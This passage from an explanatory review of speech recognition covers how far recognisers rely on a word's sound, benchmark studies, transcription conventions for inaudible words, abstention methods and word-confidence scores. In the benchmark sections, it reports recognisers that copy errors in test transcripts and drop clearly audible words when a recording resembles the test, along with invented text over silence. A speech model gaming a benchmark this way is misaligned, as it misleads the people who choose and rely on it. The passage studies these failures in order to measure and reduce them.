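The share ranged from 29% to 57% across collections. It depends on the mix of words chosen as well as on the models. Function words such as "the" and "of" are often easy to predict but made up only about 15% of the targets, so the share in ordinary speech could be higher.

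Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, a model's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much it relied on the sound (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). Eighteen values are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the table has clear counterexamples to a strong one. Granite, for example, had the lowest WER of the six models and the second-highest share of low-contribution words. Someone choosing a recogniser by WER alone could therefore pick one that often gets words right without relying much on their sound.

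Sailor and colleagues also had the models transcribe the edited recordings without feeding them the correct text. They ranked the correctly transcribed targets by AEC and divided them into five equal groups. In the lowest group, the models still wrote the silenced word 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the collection. In the highest group, they did so about 1% of the time. The rate fell from each group to the next for every model on every collection.

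Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a one-token word has a probability of 0.6 after the edit, no other token can have more than 0.4, so a recogniser that always picks the most probable token will write the word, provided that it wrote the same earlier words. Still, the test confirms that a low AEC corresponds to something a user could observe, which is that the transcript usually stays the same when the word's audio is removed.

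### Redundant sound and missing sound

A word can have a low factor even if the recogniser used its sound. Since no probability can exceed 1, a word with a probability of p without its sound can have a factor of at most 1/p. A one-token word that still gets 0.5 or more after the edit therefore cannot exceed the threshold of 2, however clearly the speaker pronounced it. The rest of the recording was enough to predict the word, so its sound was redundant.

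If lorry noise drowns out "fifteen", replacing that stretch of audio with silence removes nothing useful, so the word's factor should stay near 1. A clear but highly predictable word also has a factor close to 1. The change in the word's odds against all its rivals distinguishes the two cases because it doesn't depend on the prior. The numbers below are for invented one-token words.

| Word | Probability with its sound | Probability without it | Factor | Change in odds |
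|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and hard to guess | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 441 |
| Clear and partly predictable | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Clear and very predictable | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Under the lorry | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the sound raised the odds from 9:1 to 99:1, which is strong acoustic evidence even though the factor is only 1.1. In the bottom row, the odds did not change. The change in odds therefore separates a word with redundant sound from one with no usable sound, while the threshold of 2 counts both as low-contribution words. Sailor and colleagues do not report a version that uses odds. It would need well-calibrated probabilities, because the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 barely affects the factor but changes the odds about tenfold.

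Averaging over tokens can also make a long word look less dependent on its sound than it was, because teacher forcing supplies the beginning of the word before the recogniser has to predict the rest. Suppose "echocardiogram" takes five tokens, and silencing it lowers the probability of the first token from 0.9 to 0.1. Given that first token, the other four may be almost certain with or without the sound. The whole word then becomes nine times less probable, but its factor is the fifth root of 9, about 1.55, which counts as low. Summing over the tokens would avoid this problem but make long words harder to compare with short ones.

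The edit may also leave some of the word's sound in the audio. Speech sounds overlap, so the end of the previous word can contain traces of the next one, and forced alignment does not always find the exact boundary. Any leftover sound raises the probability in the edited copy and lowers the factor. Sailor and colleagues say that low values don't imply that a word came from linguistic context alone.

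The main obstacle to using AEC for marking transcripts is that it needs the correct text. It scores only the words in the reference transcript, so words the recogniser inserted, including many fabrications, get no score. A developer could instead feed the recogniser its own output and silence the audio where the aligner places each word. If Whisper had written "Thank you" over silence, the factor would be 1, because silencing that audio would change nothing. But the study includes no test of this method on a recogniser's own errors, and an aligner may place a fabricated word over real speech.

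Such a program would also have to make an edited copy and run the recogniser again for every word. Marking each low-contribution word would be of limited use for finding errors. If a 1,000-word Whisper transcript had 950 correct words and the share from the table applied, about 350 of those correct words would be marked.

### Silenced numbers

Lebryk and colleagues also silenced words, but to find out whether recognisers do well on public tests because they have adapted to those tests. All of them work for Hume AI, a company that develops voice AI and has a commercial interest in the answer. Hume AI publishes its own benchmark, which *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) presents partly as a remedy for overused public recordings. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird), a summary written with the model-sharing company Hugging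 Face, recommends that benchmark to people choosing a recogniser. The study's code is public, so others can check the results.

Hugging Face shares Hume AI's concern, and three months earlier it added private test recordings to its widely used ranking of speech recognisers. Its *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers can tune a model to public recordings without making it any better at transcribing other speech.

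Lebryk and colleagues silenced every occurrence of a chosen number in a clip, plus a margin of 120 milliseconds for alignment errors. They left out "one", which is often easy to predict. The best models recovered about 40% of the silenced numbers on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Rates were generally lower on audiobooks that new readers recorded after the models were trained.

On VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches, the recogniser Cohere-Transcribe recovered 27% of 92 silenced numbers. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers looked separately at the 62 numbers that were hardest to predict when the whole clip was silent, and the recogniser recovered 36% of those. It therefore recovered only two or three of the 30 supposedly easier numbers, which is strange if the difficulty score measures how guessable a number is. The score divides by the number of characters, so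 short numbers tend to look hard, which may explain part of the result.

Audio lift gives a finer measure than counting exact matches. For a stretch of reference text r, it is:

audio lift = [log P(r | clip) − log P(r | silent clip)] / number of characters in r

In the test with numbers, "clip" means the recording with the number silenced, so a positive lift means that the rest of the recording made the number more probable. For a two-character number such as "50", a lift of 1.52 per character adds up to 3.04, which means the surrounding audio made the number about 21 times as probable as it was in complete silence.

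The silent clip needed a correction because some models, without their usual instructions, responded to silence by ending the transcript. Moonshine gave the end marker a probability of 0.76 and Granite gave it 0.61, which left little for any word. Lebryk and colleagues removed the end marker from both calculations and rescaled the other probabilities. The models' tendency to end the transcript is one more sign that a recogniser's output for silence differs from the prior it applies in the middle of a sentence.

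Lift alone doesn't show that a model recognised the test. The encoder has access to the words after the number, and "draft budget" could make a particular year more likely. To keep the wording constant, the researchers had a speech synthesiser read the same 115 sentences in different voices. The "new speaker" in the table is a copy of the voice of someone who spoke in the Parliament in June 2026, after all the models had been trained.

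| Recogniser | Original recording | Copy of a test speaker's voice | Copy of a new speaker's voice | Generic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | +1.52 | +1.26 | +0.92 | +0.54 |
| Canary-Qwen | +1.22 | +1.05 | +0.65 | +0.77 |
| Higgs-Audio | +0.50 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.11 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | +0.46 | +0.51 | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| Whisper large-v3 | +0.70 | +0.89 | +0.85 | +1.01 |
| Qwen3-ASR | −0.60 | −0.56 | −1.06 | −1.14 |

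For Cohere-Transcribe, the generic voice lowered the lift from 1.52 to 0.54. In the example with "50", the surrounding audio would make the number about 3 times as probable instead of 21 times. The words around the number were the same, so the difference must come from the voice or other qualities of the sound. Whisper's lift rose with the generic voice, which suggests that synthetic speech didn't cause the drop in the other models.

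In Lebryk and colleagues' results, the lift fell with generic voices by 37% for Canary-Qwen and 41% for Phi-4. Of the first four models in the table, only Higgs-Audio came close to zero, although they write that the lift of all four "collapses toward zero". Much of the remaining lift probably comes from the neighbouring speech, which would help with any voice. It is unclear whether Whisper's high values have the same explanation.

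### Errors copied from the test transcripts

The evidence is stronger where the reference transcript is wrong. VoxPopuli contains many such errors, and a recogniser that follows the sound should not reproduce them. The researchers compared the references with the output of four recognisers and listed every difference on which all four agreed. This gave 1,113 apparent errors in 745 clips, and 93% of these errors also appeared in a set of human corrections. To score one of the four recognisers, the researchers used the differences on which the other three agreed.

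The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli reproduced 18% to 30% of these errors. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced 10% or less. Reproducing an error lowers the measured WER, so the ranking partly rewarded models for writing something the speaker didn't say.

One clip begins with an audible "Thank you, Mr President", but its reference transcript starts at "Mr President". Lebryk and colleagues report that six of the eleven models left out "Thank you" on the original recording. Five left it out with a copy of the same speaker's voice, one with a copy of a new parliamentary speaker's voice, and none with a generic voice. The models could therefore transcribe the words but left them out when the recording resembled the test.

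Some models had represented the missing words internally. In a small set of recordings that opened with thanks, Phi-4 never transcribed the thanks but included them in 61% of its Spanish translations. Granite also never transcribed them but included them in 39% of its translations.

The table compares the share of reference errors that four models copied when transcribing three kinds of audio: the original recordings, a generic voice reading the corrected sentences, and the original recordings followed by eight seconds of ordinary conversation.

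| Recogniser | Original recording | Generic voice | Conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30% | 1.6% | 6% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 1.7% | 20% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 1.3% | 6% |

The copying almost disappeared with the generic voice. Adding conversation to the end of the clip reduced it nearly as much in three of the four models, even though this didn't change how the disputed words sounded. Adding another parliamentary speech instead made no difference. Adding eight seconds from VoxPopuli to synthetic copies of new speakers' voices made five models copy 4 to 10 percentage points more of the errors than adding conversation did.

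Results from new parliamentary recordings are mixed. Cohere-Transcribe copied 12% of the apparent errors there, compared with 30% on the old test. Phi-4 copied 19% on both, and Kimi-Audio copied 14%, up from 3% on the old test. Some of these matches may have causes other than recognising a test. For instance, a human transcriber and a recogniser may both tidy up a sentence in the same way, and the panel of models would then list the result as an error.

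Lebryk and colleagues do not know how the behaviour arises in training. Training on the same speakers doesn't seem to explain it. About 40% of the speakers in the public VoxPopuli test are also in its training recordings, but the six models copied 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the others. Leaked test transcripts, training on very similar recordings, or repeatedly choosing the model version with the best test score could all contribute.

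### Recognising where a recording came from

These results show that the source of a recording also influences a recogniser's choice, along with the word's sound and the language prior. The voice, room and microphone can reveal the source, and the recogniser may have learned which words, spellings and omissions usually go with it. This cue comes from the audio outside the word's own stretch.

"Mr" and "Mister" sound identical, so the word's own audio can't determine which spelling a model writes. VoxPopuli transcripts use "Mr" and LibriSpeech transcripts use "Mister". Six of the eleven models switched between the two spellings to match the collection more often than expected by chance. The topic and style of a sentence could also indicate its collection, so this test alone doesn't isolate the effect of the voice. Eight models switched in the same way between "anyone" and "any one", although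 both spellings occur within LibriSpeech.

Using the source is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a bus company's telephone line has a characteristic hum, and its journeys usually last fifty minutes. A recogniser trained on its calls might write "fifty" whenever it detects the hum and a lorry drowns out the number. This may well be the best available guess, and Lebryk and colleagues accept that the speaker and the setting can legitimately affect a transcript. But it is still a guess, and it would be wrong on a call about an unusually short journey. The omitted "Thank you" is worse, because the recogniser followed a learned habit even though the words were clearly audible.

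The two measures treat this influence differently. Suppose that "fifty" has these invented probabilities under four conditions:

| Condition | Probability of "fifty" |
|---|---|
| The whole recording is silent | 0.05 |
| The number is silent, and a generic voice reads the other words | 0.20 |
| The number is silent in the original recording | 0.60 |
| The original recording is intact | 0.90 |

The neighbouring speech multiplies the probability by 4, the familiar voice and line by 3, and the sound of the number itself by 1.5, which makes 18 in total. Audio lift for the intact recording is based on the full 18, so it would attribute the word to its own audio even though the word mostly came from elsewhere. The version with silenced numbers is based on the 12 from the neighbouring speech and the familiar voice and line. AEC is based on the 1.5 from the sound of the number.

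AEC has the better baseline for marking doubtful words because both passes include the recogniser's knowledge of the source, so its effect cancels out. A "fifty" guessed from the hum on the line would get a factor close to 1, as would one guessed from the wording. Separating the 4 from the 3 requires a synthetic voice and a correct transcript, which is practical in a laboratory test but not for an ordinary recording whose words are in doubt.

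## How human transcribers mark words they could not hear

Human transcribers can tell that a word is doubtful without a silenced copy of the recording, and they write a tag when they can't make it out. But they also fill gaps from context, often without noticing, so some guesses go untagged.

### Hearing a sound that is not there

In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Warren cut 120 milliseconds out of a recording of the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city" and put a cough of the same length in the gap. The cut removed the first "s" of "legislatures" and the edges of the neighbouring sounds, which might have helped listeners identify it. Twenty psychology students listened through headphones, knowing that they would hear a cough. Afterwards, they circled its exact position on a typed copy of the sentence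 and said whether it had completely replaced the circled sounds.

Nineteen of the 20 students said that no speech sound was missing, and the other identified the wrong sound as missing. Nobody put the cough in the right place, and half the students put it outside the word "legislatures". A second group of 20 heard a tone instead of a cough, and all of them said that every sound was present. Even colleagues who knew that the "s" had been cut heard it as distinctly as the sounds that were there.

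When Warren left the gap silent, listeners noticed it and knew where it was. Warren and Obusek, in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations* (1971), also found that people restored missing sounds less often when the gap was silent. They report that listeners use the words after the gap, as well as those before it, to restore the sound.

Only one English word fits around the missing "s", so the students' guess was bound to be right. Warren also describes an unpublished experiment in which a cough came just before "ite", which could be the end of "kite" or "bite". When the rest of the sentence suggested something snarling dogs do, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight".

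A transcriber may therefore hear "fifteen" under the noise of the lorry and type it without a tag. This is less likely for a whole word than for part of one, since Warren reports the effect only for single sounds and clusters of two or three. It still limits any set of human labels, including the HALAS references, because annotators mark a word as inaudible only if they notice they didn't hear it.

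### Five ways to write a doubtful word

The table shows how five conventions would handle the sentence about the bus journey. Legal and commercial transcribers usually write for people who want to read or quote the text. Gail Jefferson developed her notation for conversation analysis, the detailed study of how people talk to each other. Child language researchers created CHAT. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes recordings and transcripts for research, including speech recognition. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) publishes a markup standard for scholarly editions, which also covers transcribed speech.

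| Convention | The transcriber heard no word | The transcriber guesses "fifteen" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and commercial | The journey takes [inaudible 00:12:31] minutes. | The journey takes [fifteen?] minutes. |
| Jefferson | The journey takes minutes | The journey takes (fifteen) minutes |
| CHAT | the journey takes xxx minutes . | the journey takes fifteen [?] minutes . |
| Linguistic Data Consortium | The journey takes (( )) minutes. | The journey takes ((fifteen)) minutes. |
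| TEI | The journey takes `<gap reason="inaudible"/>` minutes. | The journey takes `<unclear reason="noise" cert="medium">fifteen</unclear>` minutes. |

The time stamp in the first row lets a reader find the place in the recording and listen, which matters most if the recording is evidence. But "[inaudible]" doesn't show whether the speaker said one word or ten, and it leaves out anything the transcriber half heard. Agencies differ in how they mark a guess, and some prefer no guesses.

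Jefferson's empty parentheses are wider for longer stretches of talk, so they show roughly how much is missing. In CHAT, "xxx" can stand for one word or several. But a program that strips out punctuation would leave "xxx" intact, while turning "fifteen [?]" into a plain "fifteen".

Double parentheses mean different things in different collections of transcripts. In the Linguistic Data Consortium's transcripts they hold a guess, such as ((fifteen)), but in Jefferson's notation they hold the transcriber's own descriptions, such as ((coughs)). If someone combines the two kinds of transcript, a program that deletes ((coughs)) as a comment would also delete ((fifteen)).

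TEI keeps the most information. Its "cert" attribute records how sure the transcriber is, for example high, medium or low, and "reason" records why the passage is unclear. But the raw text is hard to read, so an editor has to decide how to display it.

All five conventions distinguish words the transcriber could not make out from words the transcriber guessed. But a guess marked "(fifteen)" may be based on a blurred word that sounded like "fifteen" or only on the topic of conversation. TEI comes closest to separating these two cases because it has another element, "supplied", for text that an editor has added. Editors use it mostly for damaged manuscripts, where they may mark a half-visible letter as "unclear" and a missing one as "supplied". Transcribers could make the same distinction for speech if they could tell which words they had restored.

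Collections made for speech recognition often record even less about words the transcriber could not hear. The transcriber guidelines in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, have a single tag for a word or sequence of words that nobody can understand. *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of survey interviews, marks unintelligible words as "[unknown]".

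### What a printed guess does to the listener

Readers who see a tagged guess know to be careful, but they also know what to listen for. Speech that a computer has heavily distorted can be barely intelligible at first, then sound obvious to people who have just read the sentence. When the text is right, reading it also helps listeners learn to follow new sentences with the same distortion. When the text is wrong, the words may seem just as clear.

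Police recordings made in secret are often so indistinct that the jury receives a police transcript to read while listening. Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician, has long warned courts that jurors can then hear the printed words in the recording even if the transcript is wrong. She argues that telling jurors to rely on their own ears does little to prevent this, because what they hear seems to confirm the text.

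Bayes' rule shows why checking the recording may not correct a bad guess. Suppose the sound favours "fifty" 3 to 1, and a reader who has seen no transcript considers both numbers equally likely. After listening, they should believe "fifteen" with a probability of 0.25. If a printed "(fifteen)" first raises their expectation to 4 to 1, the result is 4 to 3 in favour of "fifteen", or 0.57. Under the lorry, where the sound favours neither word, the reader would simply get back the expectation that the transcript gave them. (These numbers are invented, and people needn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.)

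A second listener who has seen the guess cannot check it independently. Writing "[inaudible]" with a time stamp avoids this problem but leaves out a guess that may be useful. An on-screen transcript could solve both problems by showing the gap first and revealing the guess only after the reader has listened.

### Tags in the training data

A recogniser could learn from human transcripts when to write such tags, but only if its developers keep the tags in the training data and the transcribers used them consistently. If the developers delete the tags but keep the sentences, the model learns to skip what it can't make out and write sentences like "The journey takes minutes". If they discard every recording with a tag, the model trains on less unclear speech, and the remaining transcripts always give a word for it.

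*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) describes this problem for sounds such as laughter. Some collections mark a sound and others ignore it, so training penalises the model for leaving it out in one recording and for including it in another. The remedy is to start each transcript with a code that depends on what its annotators marked. The model can then learn that a missing tag may just reflect the collection's rules. The same approach should work for unintelligible words, although a transcriber who fills in unheard words without marking them would still give the model misleading examples.

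Whisper was trained on internet transcripts whose text was barely standardised, so they will have included many kinds of bracketed notes. Radford and colleagues stopped the models from guessing speaker names, which they had learned to do from such transcripts, by training them a little further on transcripts without speaker labels.

### The symbols Whisper may not write

OpenAI's code also blocks most of the symbols that human transcribers use for doubtful words. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, the list includes round, square, curly and angle brackets, double parentheses, asterisks, slashes and musical notes. According to a comment in the code, this is to keep out speaker labels and notes about sounds, such as a name in square brackets or "( SPEAKING FOREIGN LANGUAGE )", because these are "not actually spoken in the audio". The code still allows commas, full stops, question marks and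 exclamation marks.

At every step, the program sets the score of each blocked token to minus infinity before Whisper selects one, which makes the blocked token's probability zero, as a copy of the decoding file shows (Hugging Face's *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*). Suppose Whisper gives an opening square bracket a probability of 0.6, "fifteen" 0.3 and "fifty" 0.1. With the bracket blocked, the probability of "fifteen" is rescaled to 0.75, so Whisper outputs a fairly confident number where it might otherwise have output "[inaudible]".

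Mintlify's *decoding options* confirms that the block is on by default. The published model's settings include a similar list. Hugging Face employee sanchit-gandhi removed two symbols from that list in *Allow single quotes "'" and hyphens "-"* because OpenAI's own code permits them.

Whisper's default settings block every mark in the table above except CHAT's "xxx". Whisper could still write "inaudible" without brackets, but a reader would take that for a spoken word. Developers can switch the block off, but there is little reason to expect reliable tags. Captioners don't all mark unclear speech, and a model that has learned "[inaudible]" from their captions might write it when the audio resembles certain programmes, whether or not the speech is unclear, much like "Thanks for watching".

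The effect may spread to other recognisers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that developers trained Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 on Granary, a collection with transcripts generated by Whisper. If those transcripts were generated with Whisper's default settings, they contain none of the brackets that those settings block, so the new models could not learn to use them from these transcripts.

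### Learning to write nothing

Most recent work on abstention trains recognisers to output nothing when there is no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* used clips without a voice as extra training material. With the best resulting model, the share of clips that produced text fell from 61.9% to 2.4% for silent clips and from 99.9% to 47.8% for real recordings without a voice. The word error rate on audiobooks rose by only half a percentage point. However, every model trained this way did worse than the original on FLEURS, a multilingual collection.

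The opposite error is deleting speech. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured both errors with the small version of Whisper on 630 clips without speech and 430 with speech, some of it degraded. They changed the score of the token that ends the transcript, so that Whisper could end it before writing a word. The simplest change adds 5 to that score, which multiplies the odds of ending by about 148. They also tried two changes that depend on Whisper's internal state, and compared them with ordinary detectors.

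| Method | Clips without speech that got text | Speech clips left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper unchanged | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 added to the score for ending | 24.3% | 7.4% |
| Score for ending retrained | 0.2% | 67.7% |
| Score for ending adjusted with a classifier | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Whisper's no-speech probability, new threshold | 4.3% | at most 10% |
| Separate speech detector | 1.3% | at most 10% |

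The two methods that look best in the first column return no text for a third or more of the real speech. The separate speech detector did much better, and so did Whisper's own no-speech probability once the confidence of the words could no longer override it. Borodin and colleagues picked these thresholds using the same clips, so results on new recordings may be worse. They also tested only whole clips and excluded words invented in the middle of real speech.

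*Grounded in Sound* (2026) comes closer to the case of unclear speech. The researchers trained a recogniser with reinforcement learning, which favours transcripts that earn a higher reward. Part of the reward came from a separate acoustic model that scored the output. They tested the recogniser on speech turned into noise with the same rhythm and overall mix of frequencies but no recognisable words.

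Output on this noise fell by 85% to 90% with or without the judge, so most of the drop did not come from the judge. The judge cut the remaining invented words from an average of 1.88 per clip to 1.47 for meetings recorded with headsets, from 1.55 to 1.37 with a distant microphone, and from 2.86 to 2.04 in a set with added noise.

Outputting nothing is right for music or an empty room, but it is a poor way to handle a spoken word because the reader can't tell that anything is missing. A strict speech detector causes the same problem when it removes a word.

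### A recogniser that writes a placeholder

Recognisers that write a mark in place of a single doubtful word are still rare. One reason is that word error rate (WER) counts a placeholder as a substitution, just like a wrong word, so a guess scores no worse than a placeholder and scores better when it is right.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, changed the scoring and trained Whisper's smallest version to use a placeholder:

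1. Run Whisper on recordings with known transcripts.
2. Keep every word it got right, and put placeholders where it wrote a wrong word, added one or missed one.
3. Train Whisper on these edited transcripts, so that it learns to write the placeholder itself.
4. Have it produce eight transcripts for each recording, score each one, and use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The score, called the Reliability-Aware Score (RAS), is the share of words transcribed correctly minus a cost for errors. A wrong, added or missing word costs 1, and each word covered by a placeholder costs α, a number between 0 and 1. Everything is divided by the number of words in the reference:

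RAS = (correct words − wrong, added and missing words − α × words under placeholders) / words in the reference

(A placeholder where nobody spoke also costs α.)

To set α, Huang and colleagues asked 42 people which of two transcripts was more reliable. One contained recognition errors. In the other, placeholders replaced those errors and a few correct words. The 980 judgements gave an α of 0.5064, so covering a word is penalised about half as much as getting it wrong. But the participants saw the correct text, and most of the placeholders were on real errors. The test doesn't show how people would react to a recogniser that puts many of its placeholders on correct words.

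This value of α also determines when to write a placeholder. A word with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, and a placeholder scores −0.5064. The placeholder therefore scores better only when the best guess has a probability below 0.247. "Fifteen" in the lorry example has a probability of 0.9, so it stays in the text. When there are only two candidates, the likelier one also stays, because its probability is at least 0.5.

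No permitted value of α would raise this limit above 0.5. Marking words that are probably right but still doubtful would require a larger penalty for wrong words. If the penalty were 9 instead of 1, the limit would be about 0.85. That might suit a drug dose, but it would put far more placeholders in an ordinary transcript.

The table gives the results on clearly recorded audiobooks and on TALCS, a collection of speech that mixes English and Mandarin. "Confidence threshold" means replacing every word whose probability falls below a tuned limit. In the last row, a program with access to the correct transcripts replaces all of the original Whisper's errors.

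| Method | RAS, audiobooks | RAS, mixed speech | Correct words, mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper unchanged | 0.860 | −0.109 | 58.7% |
| Confidence threshold | 0.865 | −0.065 | 56.0% |
| Trained to write placeholders | 0.881 | 0.479 | 73.9% |
| All errors replaced | 0.903 | 0.377 | 58.7% |

Training clearly did better than the threshold. On mixed speech, though, the trained model even beat the version with all its errors replaced by placeholders, which it could not have done by using placeholders alone. The share of correct words shows that it had also become better at recognising mixed speech. The same may be true of the test in which noise was as loud as the speech, where RAS rose by 0.27, because Huang and colleagues had prepared training recordings with the same noise.

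They don't report how often the model used a placeholder for a word it could have transcribed correctly, but the audiobook scores allow a rough estimate of how often it used placeholders overall. The model failed to transcribe 6.2% of the words correctly, and the reported cost implies that placeholders covered at least 1.2% of all words. If the model added no more extra words than the original Whisper, placeholders covered at most about 3.6%. So roughly two fifths to four fifths of the words it missed had no placeholder.

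The edited transcripts also keep Whisper's correct guesses, so the model learns to predict whether a word is correct rather than whether it was audible. The trained confidence scorers learn the same thing.

### Telling a speech LLM that it may abstain

A speech LLM follows written instructions, so a developer can tell it to admit when it doesn't know. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, using question answering rather than transcription and including questions that the recordings didn't answer. They compared Qwen2-Audio with a two-model system in which Whisper transcribed the recording and a text-only language model answered from the transcript.

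On recordings of human readers, Qwen2-Audio answered 94.0% of the unanswerable questions. Adding a sentence that allowed it to abstain lowered this to 69.8%, and it refused only 0.7% of the answerable questions. The pair of models went from answering 87.2% of the unanswerable questions to 67.7%, but refused 11.3% of the answerable ones.

An earlier test with a synthetic voice and different questions gave very different results. The instruction lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate from 92.5% to 17.5%, but the model also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions. The pair of models had rates of 2.5% and 6.7%, and seemed to have solved the problem.

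To find out why, Nesterenko and colleagues asked the same questions about the same passages in both kinds of voice. With the instruction, the pair of models answered 11.1% of the unanswerable questions for the synthetic voice and 65.9% for the human readers. Qwen2-Audio's rate hardly depended on the voice. The difference therefore came from Whisper's transcripts, in which "Monterey", for example, had become "Ontario". The language model received these mishearings as ordinary text, with nothing to mark them as doubtful. Tests that use only synthetic speech may greatly overestimate how often models abstain when they should.

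These questions would have had no answer even if every word had been clear, so the rates don't carry over to transcribing a covered word. Still, they suggest that asking a model several times may not reveal its doubtful answers. For 92% of the unanswerable questions, all ten of Qwen2-Audio's attempts led to the same verdict, and it typically invented the same answer each time. A measure of disagreement between the attempts was no better than chance at predicting which questions it would wrongly answer (AUC 0.506).

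A simple classifier that used the model's internal state from just before it began to answer reached 0.773. That figure may be too high, because it is the best of sixteen versions and the test included only 25 questions on which the model behaved correctly. But it suggests that a model's internal state can contain some sign that evidence is missing, even when its answers never vary.

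## Showing readers word confidence and ranked alternatives

Many commercial transcription services can return a confidence score with each word, or several ranked transcripts of the same speech. A transcript can use either to show the recogniser's guess, which a placeholder would hide, and still mark it as uncertain, unlike plain text.

### What the services return

Google's general speech service can give every word a confidence score. The six words of "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge" score between 0.969 and 0.988 in the sample output in Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels*. Google Cloud's *SpeechRecognitionAlternative* defines confidence as an estimate of how likely the recognised words are to be correct, and warns that it may be inaccurate or missing. Only the top transcript gets this score, so a developer who asks for alternatives can't see how close they came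 to being ranked first. A score of 0.0 means the service set no confidence, not that the words are certainly wrong.

AWS's *Item* defines Amazon's score similarly, with a higher score meaning a higher probability that the word matches the one spoken. For recorded files, Amazon can also return up to ten alternatives for each segment of speech between natural pauses. AWS's *Alternative transcriptions* gives an example with "rainforest" in the main transcript and "rain forest" in the alternative, where "rain" and "forest" each score 0.0037. The two versions sound the same, so the low scores reflect a preference for one spelling, not a poor match to the sound.

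Microsoft's detailed output also lists several transcripts. In its *Speech to text FAQ*, Microsoft tells developers always to take the first, even if another has a higher confidence score. In output that a customer posted in the forum question *azure speech to text how to receive nbext*, "What's the weather" scores 0.975 and "What the weather" scores 0.935. The speaker can't have said both, so the posterior probabilities of the two transcripts would add up to no more than 1. These scores add up to 1.91, so they can't be posterior probabilities of competing transcripts.

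According to *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* from AssemblyAI, another provider, the company's scores combine the probabilities from an acoustic model and a language model. A guess can therefore score as high as a clearly heard word, and the other providers' definitions don't rule this out either.

Some newer models don't provide word confidence. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* lists it among the features that Chirp 3, Google's latest multilingual recogniser, doesn't support. The service still returns a value for each word, but Google says it "isn't truly a confidence score". A program written for the older models could keep shading words according to that value.

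OpenAI returns token log probabilities for gpt-4o-transcribe and its smaller version, but doesn't list them for the newer gpt-transcribe. Microsoft's *gpt-transcribe* dates that model's current version to July 2026. The older whisper-1 service returns only start and end times for each word, along with Whisper's three warning signs for each segment. OpenAI's documentation now gives the threshold for the no-speech probability as 1.0, which no probability can exceed, so a developer who followed it would never treat a segment as silent.

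One of OpenAI's samples transcribes lines from the song "What a Wonderful World". Every word has a probability above 0.98, and the probability for "bright" rounds to 1. Anyone who knows the song could complete most of these lines without hearing them, so the probabilities don't show how much the recording contributed to the transcript.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) recommends the model for uses including clinical notes and legal records. Its sample output has no word scores and gives every phrase a confidence of 0. The card doesn't explain the zeros, but they may mean that the model set no confidence score, as a 0 does in Google's output.

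### Nine services as error detectors

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports a test of how well errors can be found from word confidence. The researchers ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers and marked every word that scored below a threshold. Precision and recall in the table are calculated per word, not per clip as in the HALAS tests.

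| Recogniser | WER | Average best threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
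| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

At Whisper's averages, a transcript with 60 wrong words would have about 32 of them marked, along with 35 correct words. The other 28 wrong words would be unmarked. These counts exclude words missing from the transcript.

Even these results are better than a user could expect, because Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript separately, which requires knowing where the errors are. The best threshold also varied a lot between recordings, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.22 for Whisper.

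### How marks change what people check

Marking doubtful words can help a reader find errors, but it can also lead the reader to assume that unmarked words are right. Vertanen and Kristensson measured both effects in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008). They used an HMM recogniser and took each word's confidence from a confusion network. Their program underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger colour for lower confidence. It also underlined gaps where the recogniser might have missed a word, with a wider gap for a more likely omission.

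Sixteen volunteers dictated passages of about 20 words from news articles. Each passage then disappeared, and they clicked on every error they could find in the transcript. The program corrected each error immediately, so typing speed didn't affect the result. Each person did 20 passages with underlining and 20 without. The recogniser's word error rate was 8.5%.

| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
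|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | 84% |
| Confidence of 0.9 or less, visibly underlined | 81% | 92% |
| Confidence above 0.9, no visible underlining | 82% | 71% |

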